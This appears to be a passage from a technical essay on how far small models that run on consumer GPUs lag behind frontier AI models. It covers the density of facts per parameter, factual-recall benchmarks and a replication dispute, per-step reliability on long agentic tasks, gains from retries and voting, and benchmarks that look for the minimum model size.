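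These corrections change the direction of the trend only if they grow over time. A fixed fourfold density advantage would cut the lag in the first example from 12.6 to 7.2 months, but the lag would still grow by 2.4 months a year.

### Unknown inputs

Leading closed labs do not usually disclose the size of their models. Epoch AI's dataset for the 2025 regression gives a parameter count for only one frontier model, GPT-4 from 2023. The count is 1.8 trillion, which OpenAI has not confirmed. A twofold error in frontier model size changes the lag by 2.7 months if density doubles every 3.5 months, and by 4.4 months if it doubles every 7 months.

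The growth rate of frontier models is just as uncertain. Moonshot AI went from 1 trillion parameters in Kimi K2 to 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3 a year later, a doubling about every eight months. But if GPT-4 really had 1.8 trillion parameters in 2023, the largest models took three years to grow to 2.8 trillion, a doubling about every five years. Kimi K3 was not the most capable model of its time, so neither figure measures growth at the frontier.

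The table shows how the results depend on these inputs. In all rows, the card holds 40 billion parameters, its capacity doubles every 125 months, and small models have no density advantage.

| Frontier size | Frontier doubling time | Density doubling time | Lag | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 12 months | 3.5 months | 12.6 months | +2.4 months |
| 1 trillion | 12 months | 7 months | 20.5 months | +4.0 months |
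| 1 trillion | 12 months | 16 months | 31.8 months | +6.2 months |
| 1 trillion | 8 months | 3.5 months | 11.3 months | +3.4 months |
| 1 trillion | 60 months | 3.5 months | 15.4 months | +0.3 months |
| 5 trillion | 12 months | 3.5 months | 18.9 months | +2.4 months |

Slower frontier growth makes the current lag longer because it means older frontier models were already large. It also keeps the lag nearly constant.

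The row with a 16-month density doubling time uses the slow rate implied by estimates of training efficiency, and its lag of almost 32 months is far longer than any measured above. Small models would have to be more than seven times as dense as large ones to reduce that lag to 12 months. If frontier models have about a trillion parameters, the observed lags are therefore some evidence that density has been doubling in less than 16 months, at least on the benchmarks that Epoch AI used. For long agentic tasks, where there are fewer measurements and the lags are longer, the doubling time could be much closer to 16 months.

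## Tests of stored facts, which do not follow the density trend

Most of the lags measured so far come from benchmarks of reasoning, academic knowledge and short tasks. Small models are years behind the frontier on rare facts, because each fact has to be stored separately. A model that has learned to multiply can work out products that never appeared in its training data, but it can't use a general rule to work out that Hunan Normal University was founded in 1938. General knowledge can narrow the range of plausible years, but singling out one year among 500 still takes log2(500), or about 9 bits of information, which the model has to store in its parameters whatever its architecture or training method.

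### How much a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can store. They trained models on biographies of invented people, whose details were drawn at random from lists of known length. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes 16 bits, a university chosen from 300 takes 8.2, and all of a person's details together take about 48. Since the researchers knew how much information the data contained, they could calculate from a model's errors how much it had learned. Across many model sizes and several architectures, models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and 1 bit when it appeared only 100 times.

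Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on ever larger sets of random data until they could memorize no more. That figure covers everything a model retains about its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that a model can also give when asked, so their figure is the better guide to what an agent can use. By their estimate, a model with 40 billion parameters, about the most that fits on a 32 GB card, could hold

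40 billion × 2 bits = 80 billion bits = 10 GB

of facts. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would be 18 GB. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so even the lower ceiling is high.

But 40 billion parameters fit on the card only at about four bits each, so each parameter can store at most four bits of information. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, compressing a trained model to eight bits per parameter caused no loss of knowledge, but compressing it to four left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) found an even larger loss in models with about 25 million parameters, though models they trained at four bits from the start kept much more.

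| Condition | Facts per parameter | Ceiling for 40 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized random data | 3.6 bits | 18 GB |
| 16-bit or 8-bit parameters, each fact repeated 1,000 times | 2 bits | 10 GB |
| Trained at 4 bits (tiny models) | 1.0 to 1.2 bits | 5 to 6 GB |
| Compressed to 4 bits after training | 0.7 bits | 3.5 GB |
| Compressed to 4 bits after training (tiny models) | 0.12 to 0.17 bits | 0.6 to 0.9 GB |

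If these results carried over to large models, the usual advice to run the largest model that fits at four bits would be wrong for storing facts. With a 100,000-token history, a 32 GB card holds 22 billion parameters at eight bits, which could store 44 billion bits of facts. It holds 43 billion parameters at four bits, but compressing them after training would reduce what they store to 30 billion bits. Training at four bits would remove this disadvantage, but training at lower precision would not help further. Paudel and Sheshappanavar's best models stored 0.31 bits of facts per bit of memory at four-bit precision, 0.30 at three-bit and 0.26 with parameters that have only three possible values.

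The loss is probably smaller in ordinary models. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning depends nearly 40% more strongly on the number of bits than memorization does. The experiments with invented people filled the models to capacity, so any rounding error was likely to destroy some of the stored facts. Facts that appear often in ordinary text may survive better.

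Ordinary models also fall short of the ceiling because much of their training text contains little worth remembering. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with one part of useful text, models stored 20 times fewer of the useful facts that appeared 100 times. Marking the useful text with a label, such as the name of a reliable website, reduced the loss to a factor of two. Developers could therefore still raise the number of facts per parameter with better data, but they cannot keep doubling it, because a single doubling from 2 bits would fill a four-bit parameter.

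### Recall at a fixed size

Bojie Li of the AI company Pine AI tested this on real models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which Li published in April 2026 and has since revised, contains 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Li ran the questions on six models, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and assigned each question to a tier according to the weakest model that answered it correctly. Questions that none of the models could answer went into the seventh tier. The questions cover facts such as the capital of Norway (first tier), the founding year of Eliot, Maine (fifth), and the river into which Russia's Bolshaya Khopa flows (seventh).

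Accuracy rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size. For 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, Li's fit is

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log10(N)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The R² is 0.91. The line predicts 50% for a model with 40 billion parameters and 72% for one with a trillion. If a 48 GB card that holds 70 billion parameters arrives in 2028, it will add about four points.

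The table shows where small models fall behind. All five models answered at least 95% of the questions in the first two tiers.

| Model | Overall | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 43% | 65% | 32% | 7% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 47% | 68% | 34% | 13% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52% | 84% | 49% | 17% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning (1.6 trillion parameters) | 77% | 97% | 96% | 84% | 46% |
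| GPT-5.5 Pro (size undisclosed) | 83% | 98% | 98% | 94% | 72% |

For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicts accuracy better than the number of active ones, with an R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, in which a dense model stored only 1.3 times as many facts as a 32-expert model of the same total size that used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time.

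Offloading therefore helps more with facts than with skills. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 75%, although the rule of thumb used earlier puts its equivalent dense size at only 61 billion parameters. Li's line predicts 63% for the model's 284 billion total parameters, 12 points below its actual score, so single models can differ considerably from the line.

### The trend over time

To test whether newer models recall more at the same size, Li added the release date to the regression for 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026. In this version, multiplying the number of parameters by ten adds 0.149 to accuracy. If density for facts doubled every 3.5 months, as the densing law estimates for general benchmarks, accuracy at a fixed size would rise each month by

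0.149 × log10(2) / 3.5 ≈ 0.013

or about 15 percentage points a year. Li's own figure is 0.0129. The measured gain was 0.0013 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033, so it may be zero.

Li ran a similar regression on the scores that developers had published for other benchmarks. SimpleQA is OpenAI's test of short factual questions.

| Benchmark | Open-weight models | Monthly gain at a fixed size |
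|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 points |
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | 100 | 0.13 points |

Scores on the two purely factual tests barely moved, while scores on difficult science questions rose by two points a month. The SimpleQA result is weak evidence on its own because it covers only ten models, but the contrast with the science questions makes it unlikely that the regression is just failing to detect progress. Longer reasoning has helped small models on many other tests but adds little here. Across 30 models that Li tested with and without it, accuracy rose by an average of 2.3 points, with no benefit for the most obscure tier of facts.

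The result rules out a doubling time of 3.5 months for facts, but not slow growth. In Li's regression, doubling the number of parameters adds 0.045 to accuracy. Dividing this by the measured gain gives a doubling time of 35 months, or 14 months at the upper end of the gain's confidence interval. Rare facts per parameter could therefore have grown about as fast as the slower estimates based on training compute suggest.

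Refusals might also hide some progress, because Li scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while its predecessor declined 15%, and Sonnet 4 scored far lower overall. Both are closed models and were not part of the regression, but open-weight models that became similarly cautious would lower the trend.

A flat trend also does not prove that the models of 2023 had no room for more facts. Developers may have focused training on mathematics and code because customers pay for those skills, not for the founding years of small towns. Either way, newer models that run on a consumer GPU have better skills but store roughly as many rare facts as older ones.

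### The replication and the revised version

Benjamin and Lawrence, who also criticized the densing law, reran Li's analysis soon after its release and found two serious problems. They judged 131 of the 1,400 questions to be ambiguous or wrong. For example, the expected answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in is "Greenland", but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. A quarter of the questions about computer scientists used a name that several researchers share.

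The other problem was that the scoring code in Li's first version raised any negative score for a tier to zero, although the paper said it did not. Scores could be negative because each wrong answer lost a point. The adjustment mainly helped small models, which guess more. Without it, models with fewer than a billion parameters averaged about −0.39 instead of 0.05.

The flaw matters most for estimating the size of closed models, which was Li's original aim. Li estimated a closed model's size from the fitted line, and inflated scores for small models made the line too flat, so a slightly higher score implied a much larger model. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence don't trust the new number either, and see the size of the change as evidence that the method is unreliable.

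The trend stayed flat in every check the researchers ran, with the monthly gain at a fixed model size always within 0.004 of zero. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out versions with reasoning, removed the open-weight models that Li had used to sort the questions, and tried both scoring methods. Li says the result falsifies the densing law, but the researchers argue that it only limits the law's scope, because Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover the recall of facts. Li accepts that the law holds for skills such as reasoning, so the dispute is mostly about wording.

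In a reply to the post, Li acknowledged that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them. The revised version no longer deducts points for wrong answers, so scores cannot fall below zero and the adjustment has no effect. It drops 89 faulty questions, fewer than the 131 that Benjamin and Lawrence had flagged, and gives size ranges for closed models instead of single estimates. The range for GPT-5.5, 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, is too wide to show how large frontier models are, which was one of the main unknowns in the lag formula.

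### The lag on rare facts

If the density of facts doesn't grow at all, the term for density drops out of that formula, and small models catch up only with the smaller frontier models of the past:

L = log2(N_frontier / N_card) × f

In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter frontier that doubles in size every 12 months, the lag on a card that holds 40 billion parameters is 4.64 × 12, or about 56 months. It grows by almost 11 months a year.

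In Li's results, no model with up to 40 billion parameters scored above 55%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI first released in early 2023, scored 62%. These scores suggest that small models from 2026 are more than three years behind on rare facts, compared with roughly 6 to 12 months on most of the benchmarks in the previous section.

### Looking facts up

An agent with a search tool can look facts up on a hard drive or the web instead of answering from memory. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or roughly 27 GB of plain text, which would fill most of a 32 GB card but only a small part of an ordinary hard drive. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), by Mallen and colleagues, which Li cites, found that retrieval succeeds on less popular facts that models fail to recall. On such questions, models with retrieval beat much larger models without it.

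Retrieved text takes up memory too, but only while the agent keeps it. A 24 GB card running Qwen3.8-27B has room for about seven 10,000-token pages, or four times as many with a four-bit cache.

There is also some evidence that agents can do well with few stored facts. Qwen3.5-27B beat GPT-5 on Artificial Analysis' agentic tests, even though it scored only 52% on Li's questions about rare facts, compared with 77% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The two models differ in many other ways, though, and Alibaba may have trained its model more heavily for agentic tests.

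The strongest objection to relying on search is that factual tests make it look easier than it is. A question about a town or a researcher already contains the name to search for, but an agent fixing a program may have to realize that a suitable library exists, or that an error message points to a known problem, before it knows what to search for.

Li's data suggest that such pointers need less space than the details behind them. Models recalled the names of prominent places and institutions 73% of the time but their founding years only 47% of the time, because text about a famous bridge repeats its name far more often than its opening date. Models also recognized at least 86% of the researchers whose work was tied to a widely used software tool or had its own Wikipedia page. By the same logic, a small coding agent probably remembers that a popular library exists and how to call its main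 functions, and needs the documentation mostly for rare options. It would be at a greater disadvantage with obscure or specialized software.

An agent must also detect when it lacks a fact. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed to correctly answer a question in the three hardest tiers, they gave a wrong answer 89% to 97% of the time instead of indicating that they lacked the answer. The small versions of GPT-5 gave wrong answers in only 3% to 4% of such cases. Both groups are small models, so the difference must come largely from training, and developers can probably teach a small model when to search.

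Judging search results may be harder to teach. A model with many stored facts can check a web page against them, while a model with few has to compare several pages or rely on the first. Each search also adds a chance of error. If 2% of searches led an agent to a wrong fact that it never corrected, about a third of tasks with 20 searches would contain at least one such error.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse than the larger V4-Pro on the hardest agent tasks. A lack of stored facts could explain this, but the model may instead have been less skilled at long tasks.

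An experiment could separate these explanations by giving small and large models the same long tasks with and without search. If search closed most of the gap, missing facts would have been the main problem, and adding search to a home computer would fix it cheaply. A stricter version would use a software library invented for the test, with full documentation available to every model. No model could have stored facts about that library, so any remaining advantage of the larger models would come from skill or broader background knowledge.

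## Controlled experiments on model size and long tasks

In experiments that supply every fact and the plan, larger models still complete more steps than small ones, so missing facts cannot fully explain why small models struggle with long tasks. Much of the difference comes from per-step reliability, because small differences in it build up over a long task.

### Why long tasks magnify small differences

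Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes a task of H steps with probability p^H. Setting this to one half gives the length of task that it completes half the time:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Per-step reliability | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
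| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 82% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

When reliability is high, halving the error rate doubles the length of the tasks an agent can complete. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% adds half a point to the score on a single-step test, but it increases that length from 69 steps to 138.

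Real agents depart from this formula. Ord proposed a version of it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute that a human would need to do the task. It predicts that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord later concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

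Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that data on average success cannot establish whether the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If some tasks are easy and others of the same length are nearly impossible, average success declines gradually even when the risk within each task is constant or rising.

Zhao also found that models make more mistakes on the same steps when those steps are part of a longer task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, worked through chains of simple arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in 72% when it had 48. The accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell by 31.5 percentage points in a similar comparison of 48 and 96 steps. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused much of the drop. Short tests can therefore overestimate reliability on long tasks.

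*Beyond pass@1* (2026) likewise reports that reliability falls faster than it would if steps failed independently, and attributes this to errors that are correlated across steps. But correlation alone would make reliability fall more slowly, because at the same average error rate it would concentrate the mistakes in fewer runs and leave more runs flawless. An error rate that rises with task length is a better explanation.

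### Supplying the knowledge and the plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that tests only whether a model can carry out a plan, because the model is given both the plan and the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that gives each of 100 five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. The plan is a series of these words, given one per turn. On each turn, the model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total.

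The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all answering without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If mistakes were independent from turn to turn, its average reliability would be at most about 95.5% per turn.

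The number of turns a model could complete grew with size in both families, with no sign of diminishing returns, although three or four sizes per family are too few to establish a formula. The models were nearly perfect when looking up numbers and adding them were tested separately, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of the total. All seven models would fit on a 32 GB card at four bits per parameter, so size matters even among models that home users can run.

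Reasoning made an even larger difference when the model had to add many numbers in a single turn. Without written working, neither Qwen3-32B nor the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 could reliably add more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432. Larger Qwen3 and Gemma3 models still lasted longer than smaller ones when they used reasoning or written working to add ten numbers per turn.

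### How earlier mistakes cause new ones

The models also became less accurate as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start. The drop was smaller in larger models and almost vanished in those with more than 200 billion parameters.

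Adding errors to the history reduced accuracy further, and using a larger model did not help. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3, whose accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had taught the reasoning models to aim for correct answers instead of likely text. The software also deletes old reasoning, so the model works out each turn from scratch. Simply prompting Gemma3 to think step by step did not remove the effect.

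This fix does not always work. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check those solutions before solving the problem themselves. The table shows accuracy on a set of hard competition problems from 2024.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 52% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 31% |
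| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 41% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 88% |

Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not solve the problem. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), more than 75% of the wrong answers that open-weight models gave to multiple-choice science questions repeated a mistake already in the conversation.

The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differ. Each turn of the adding task has a new sum, while in Cheng and colleagues' tests the wrong draft is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve. The failed fixes that accumulate while an agent debugs a program are similar to those drafts, so small reasoning models are probably still vulnerable when debugging, one of the most common uses of home agents.

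### One reliability figure per model

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) fitted the formula p^H, where p is per-step reliability and H is the number of steps, to results from nine models on four kinds of task with 2 to 32 steps. Most of the models date from 2024, and six are open, with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters. The formula fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. Among the open models, per-step reliability rose with size, but its correlation with the logarithm of size was only 0.36, so size explained about 13% of the variation.

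The differences are clearer in the one task that required tools, where the agent followed a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. The table leaves out the smallest open model, which failed at every length.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
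| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

A two-step test did not distinguish these models. At eight steps, the models with 70 billion parameters or more succeeded at least five times as often as the small ones.

The exact figures deserve less trust. All are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 attempts each, so Qwen2.5-7B's apparent improvement on longer tasks is probably noise. A single per-step reliability figure also fits this task poorly. At constant reliability, a model that completes eight steps 87% of the time would complete 16 steps 76% of the time, but Qwen2.5-72B did so only 13% of the time. Mittal found that per-step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The paper's projections for popular benchmarks are unusable because they give a 42% success rate over eight steps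 for an average reliability of 61%, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

Mittal's models did worse when the software shortened their history, but Sinha and colleagues' models did better when they saw only the latest turns. The adding task requires models to remember only the latest total. Agents often need older information, so trimming their history to save memory may make them less reliable.

### Whether newer small models are more reliable

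No one appears to have repeated either experiment on the small models of 2026. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) is the closest substitute. It tested 15 open-weight models on a single 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti. In the order task, which resembles the adding task, the agent keeps a running total of a purchase. In the tools task, the agent changes a customer's five orders through tool calls and has to remember what each order contains. Each model did 15 runs of each task, with 150 steps per run.

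The table selects models that allow a comparison over time. The last column applies the formula for independent steps.

| Model | Released | Errors per step, order task | Errors per step, tools task | Tools steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | September 2024 | 1.2% | 7.0% | 9 |
| Ministral 3 3B | December 2025 | 1.2% | 4.9% | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 14 |
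| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 0.2% | 5.2% | 13 |
| Ministral 3 8B | December 2025 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 23 |
| Ministral 3 14B | December 2025 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 31 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 0.05% | 1.2% | 56 |

In the tools task, the Ministral models made about a third fewer errors than Llama models of the same size released 15 to 17 months earlier. Qwen3 8B did no better than the older Llama in the tools task, but it made far fewer errors in the order task.

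These figures allow a rough estimate of how fast density grew for agents. Across the three Ministral models, doubling the parameters reduced the error rate in the tools task by about 30%. At that rate, the improvement over Llama equals 1.0 doubling of size for the 3-billion-parameter models and 1.3 doublings for the 8-billion ones, so density doubled every 13 to 14 months. That is close to the 16 months implied by training efficiency and much slower than the densing law's 3.5 months.

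The estimate is fragile because the confidence intervals overlap, the models come from different developers, and results on the order task range from a doubling every five months to no progress, depending on which models are compared. The test also leaves out long reasoning, which has improved greatly in small models, because even Qwen3.8 27B took only 1.5 seconds per step. That model must have run at less than its usual 17 GB to fit on the card, which may have made it less reliable.

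### Small gains and small gaps

A density gain can greatly improve a model's performance on long tasks while barely changing it on short ones. If another doubling of density cut Qwen3.8 27B's error rate in the tools task by 30%, its single-step accuracy would rise only from 98.8% to 99.1%, but the task length it completes half the time would rise from 56 steps to 81. If every doubling had the same effect, that length would double every seven months with density doubling every 3.5 months, or every 27 months with density doubling every 14 months.

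By the same arithmetic, a small model can be further behind than its average accuracy suggests. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested how well open-weight models transform long lists and tables, record by record, without reasoning. At the greatest length, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got 41% of the records right on average and the 122-billion-parameter version got 44%. But the smaller model completed 2 of 240 documents without an error, compared with 11 for the larger one and 41 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which averaged 55%.

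*Fara-1.5* (2026) gives weaker evidence from agents that operate a computer. Models of three sizes had similar success rates on runs of the same length, except on the longest runs, where the larger models did better. The comparison did not separate run length from task difficulty, because harder tasks take more steps.

A large gap in task length can correspond to a short lag in time. If a frontier model can complete tasks ten times as long as a small model can, the small model is 3.3 doublings behind. Frontier models take about 23 months to improve that much at the 207-day doubling time in METR's 2025 study, but less than ten months at the newer estimate of 88.6 days. These lags are only approximate when task length is measured in steps, because the doubling times are for working time.

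### Buying reliability with time

Users of small models can make up for some errors by checking and trying again. The simplest method is to repeat the whole task until it succeeds, and the average time is then

time per success = time per attempt / probability of success

Siraj and Barbati use this formula to find when a small model stops being worthwhile. On their GPU, Ministral 3 8B took 0.6 seconds per step in the tools task. Qwen3.8 27B was slower but more reliable. By the formula, both models need about 135 seconds per successful 50-step task. At 100 steps, the smaller model needs 20 minutes and the larger one a little over eight minutes.

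Retries can also make up for smaller model size on short programming problems. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) ran three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on a 6 GB GPU and gave each up to eight more attempts after a failure.

| Parameters | First attempt | With up to eight fresh retries | With retries that show the failed program and test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 57% | 75% | 69% |
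| 3 billion | 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 7 billion | 71% | 82% | 81% |

When it could retry from scratch, the smallest model beat the first attempt of a model almost five times its size. About half the gain came from the first two retries. The smaller models did worse when shown their failed program than when starting over, because they often returned nearly the same program. But these tasks were single functions, and an automatic test recognized every correct answer, whereas many agent tasks have no such test.

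Asking the model to check itself is less dependable. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total on every turn, Gemma3 improved at first but filled its context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved. Reasoning models sometimes recover from errors without such instructions. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as models without reasoning on problems where step-by-step work helps.

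A program around the model, often called scaffolding, can instead divide the task and check each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move. The software discarded overlong or badly formatted answers and kept sampling until one move had three more votes than any other. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

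If there is only one competing wrong answer and errors are independent, the correct answer wins by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, sampling answers until one leads by two votes reduces the error rate per step from 1% to 0.01%. The length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to about 6,800, with roughly twice as many calls per step. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a consumer GPU, would be the cheapest open-weight model for their puzzle.

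The table estimates how long these methods would take on a home GPU for a task of 100 steps at 99% reliability. It assumes 1,000 generated tokens per step and the RTX 5090's theoretical limit of about 105 tokens a second for a 27-billion-parameter model. It excludes the time needed to read tool results.

| Method | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37% | 16 minutes |
| Repeat the whole task until it succeeds | Almost 100% | 43 minutes |
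| Require a two-vote lead at every step | 99% | 32 minutes |

Voting could take less time than this, because a card with enough memory for the extra cache can generate several answers in parallel while reading the weights only once.

The puzzle is unusually well suited to voting because the strategy is known, each step is tiny, and identical answers are easy to recognize. Voting fails if the model tends to make the same mistake every time, which may be why it helped only marginally when Sinha and colleagues tried it with Gemma3-12B. Retries and voting make home agents more useful but may not reduce their lag behind frontier models, which can use the same methods.

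Repeating a task also doesn't help when a mistake is permanent, as with a payment or a deleted file. In Siraj and Barbati's measurements, even Qwen3.8 27B can complete only about nine steps of the tools task with a 90% chance of success on the first attempt.

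## Benchmarks of small agents and the question of a minimum size

Small agents become less reliable as tasks get longer, and some kinds of agentic work might also require a minimum model size. If a task required at least 100 billion parameters, no growth in density would make it possible on a 32 GB card. Benchmarks that compare agents of many sizes can help find such limits, but their results are easy to misread because "minimum size" can mean three different things.

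### Three meanings of minimum size

A *current minimum* is the size below which the models of a given date fail at a task. One benchmark is enough to find it if the benchmark covers many sizes and some larger models succeed. If the large models fail too, the task is hard at every size tested, and the failures of small models are not evidence about size.

A *permanent minimum* is the size below which no training would ever be enough for agentic work. Today's failures cannot establish one, because someone may later train a better model of the same size. A single success below a proposed minimum would refute it. Evidence for a permanent minimum would have to be years of serious attempts that kept failing, or a theoretical limit like the one on how many facts a parameter can store.

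A *slowdown size* is the size below which capability per parameter still grows, but more slowly than in larger models. To detect it, researchers need results at several fixed sizes over several years. They could then add one term to the regression suggested earlier for agentic density:

log-odds of success = c + s × log2(N) + r × t + q × t × log2(N)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions and t is the release date in months. The new constant q measures how much faster models improve for each doubling of size. With r = 0.05 and q = 0.01, the log-odds rise by 0.05 a month for a model with 1 billion parameters and by 0.10 a month for one with 32 billion. If q is zero, models of all sizes improve equally fast. No one appears to have fitted this equation to agentic tasks.

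A permanent minimum size above 40 billion parameters would matter most for a projection, because it would rule out some tasks on today's consumer cards, whereas a minimum that applies only to current models would delay them.

### Where current models fail

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) looked directly for the minimum model sizes that agentic tasks currently require. It sorted 30 tasks into six levels of difficulty, each adding one new demand. The agents use eight simple tools on an invented database, so no website can change during the test and the answers cannot have leaked into training data. The paper tested 16 open-weight models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, along with GPT-5.

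The table shows the smallest open-weight model that reached each success rate. A model counts only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval reached that rate.

| Level | Step limit | 60% success | 70% success | 80% success | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 1 | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 80% |
| One tool call | 2 | 1.7 billion | 3 billion | 3 billion | 98% |
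| Two calls, the second using the first one's result | 4 | 2 billion | 2 billion | None | 82% |
| Choosing the next step based on a result | 6 | None | None | None | 51% |
| Combining sources that may conflict | 8 | None | None | None | 42% |
| Long planning under fixed constraints | 10 | None | None | None | 10% |

In May 2026, the minimum size for making one or two tool calls was thus about 2 to 3 billion parameters. The three hardest levels have no known minimum, because even GPT-5 scored below 60% on them. Among open-weight models, one with 4 billion parameters scored highest on combining sources (36%) and one with 8 billion scored highest on long planning (16%), both ahead of the largest models.

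The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Each model was run 125 times per level, but on only 25 prompts (five tasks, each in five wordings). Most scores are multiples of 4%, which suggests that repeated runs of the same prompt nearly always gave the same result. With 25 independent results, a score of 80% has an interval of roughly 64% to 96%. The model with 2 billion parameters would then reach the 60% target for two-call chains but not the 70% target.

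Some failures also have little to do with size. On AgentFloor, Ministral 3 14B passed 24% of the tasks with one tool call, while the 8-billion-parameter version passed 84%. The 14B model made fewer errors than the 8B in Siraj and Barbati's customer-service test, so its AgentFloor result may come from a mismatch between the model and the test software. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect such a mismatch in another model, Mistral Small 3.2, which scored 93% on tasks with one call and 16% on tasks with two.

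Agostino and D'Souza (2026), in *Herding CATs*, proposed a current minimum of 3 billion parameters. In March 2026, they tested 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters on 115 tasks, using consumer hardware. The tasks included editing files, searching the web and passing work to other agents, and a program checked the outcomes. They concluded that models below 3 billion parameters sometimes choose the right tool but cannot reliably fill in its arguments or put several operations in order.

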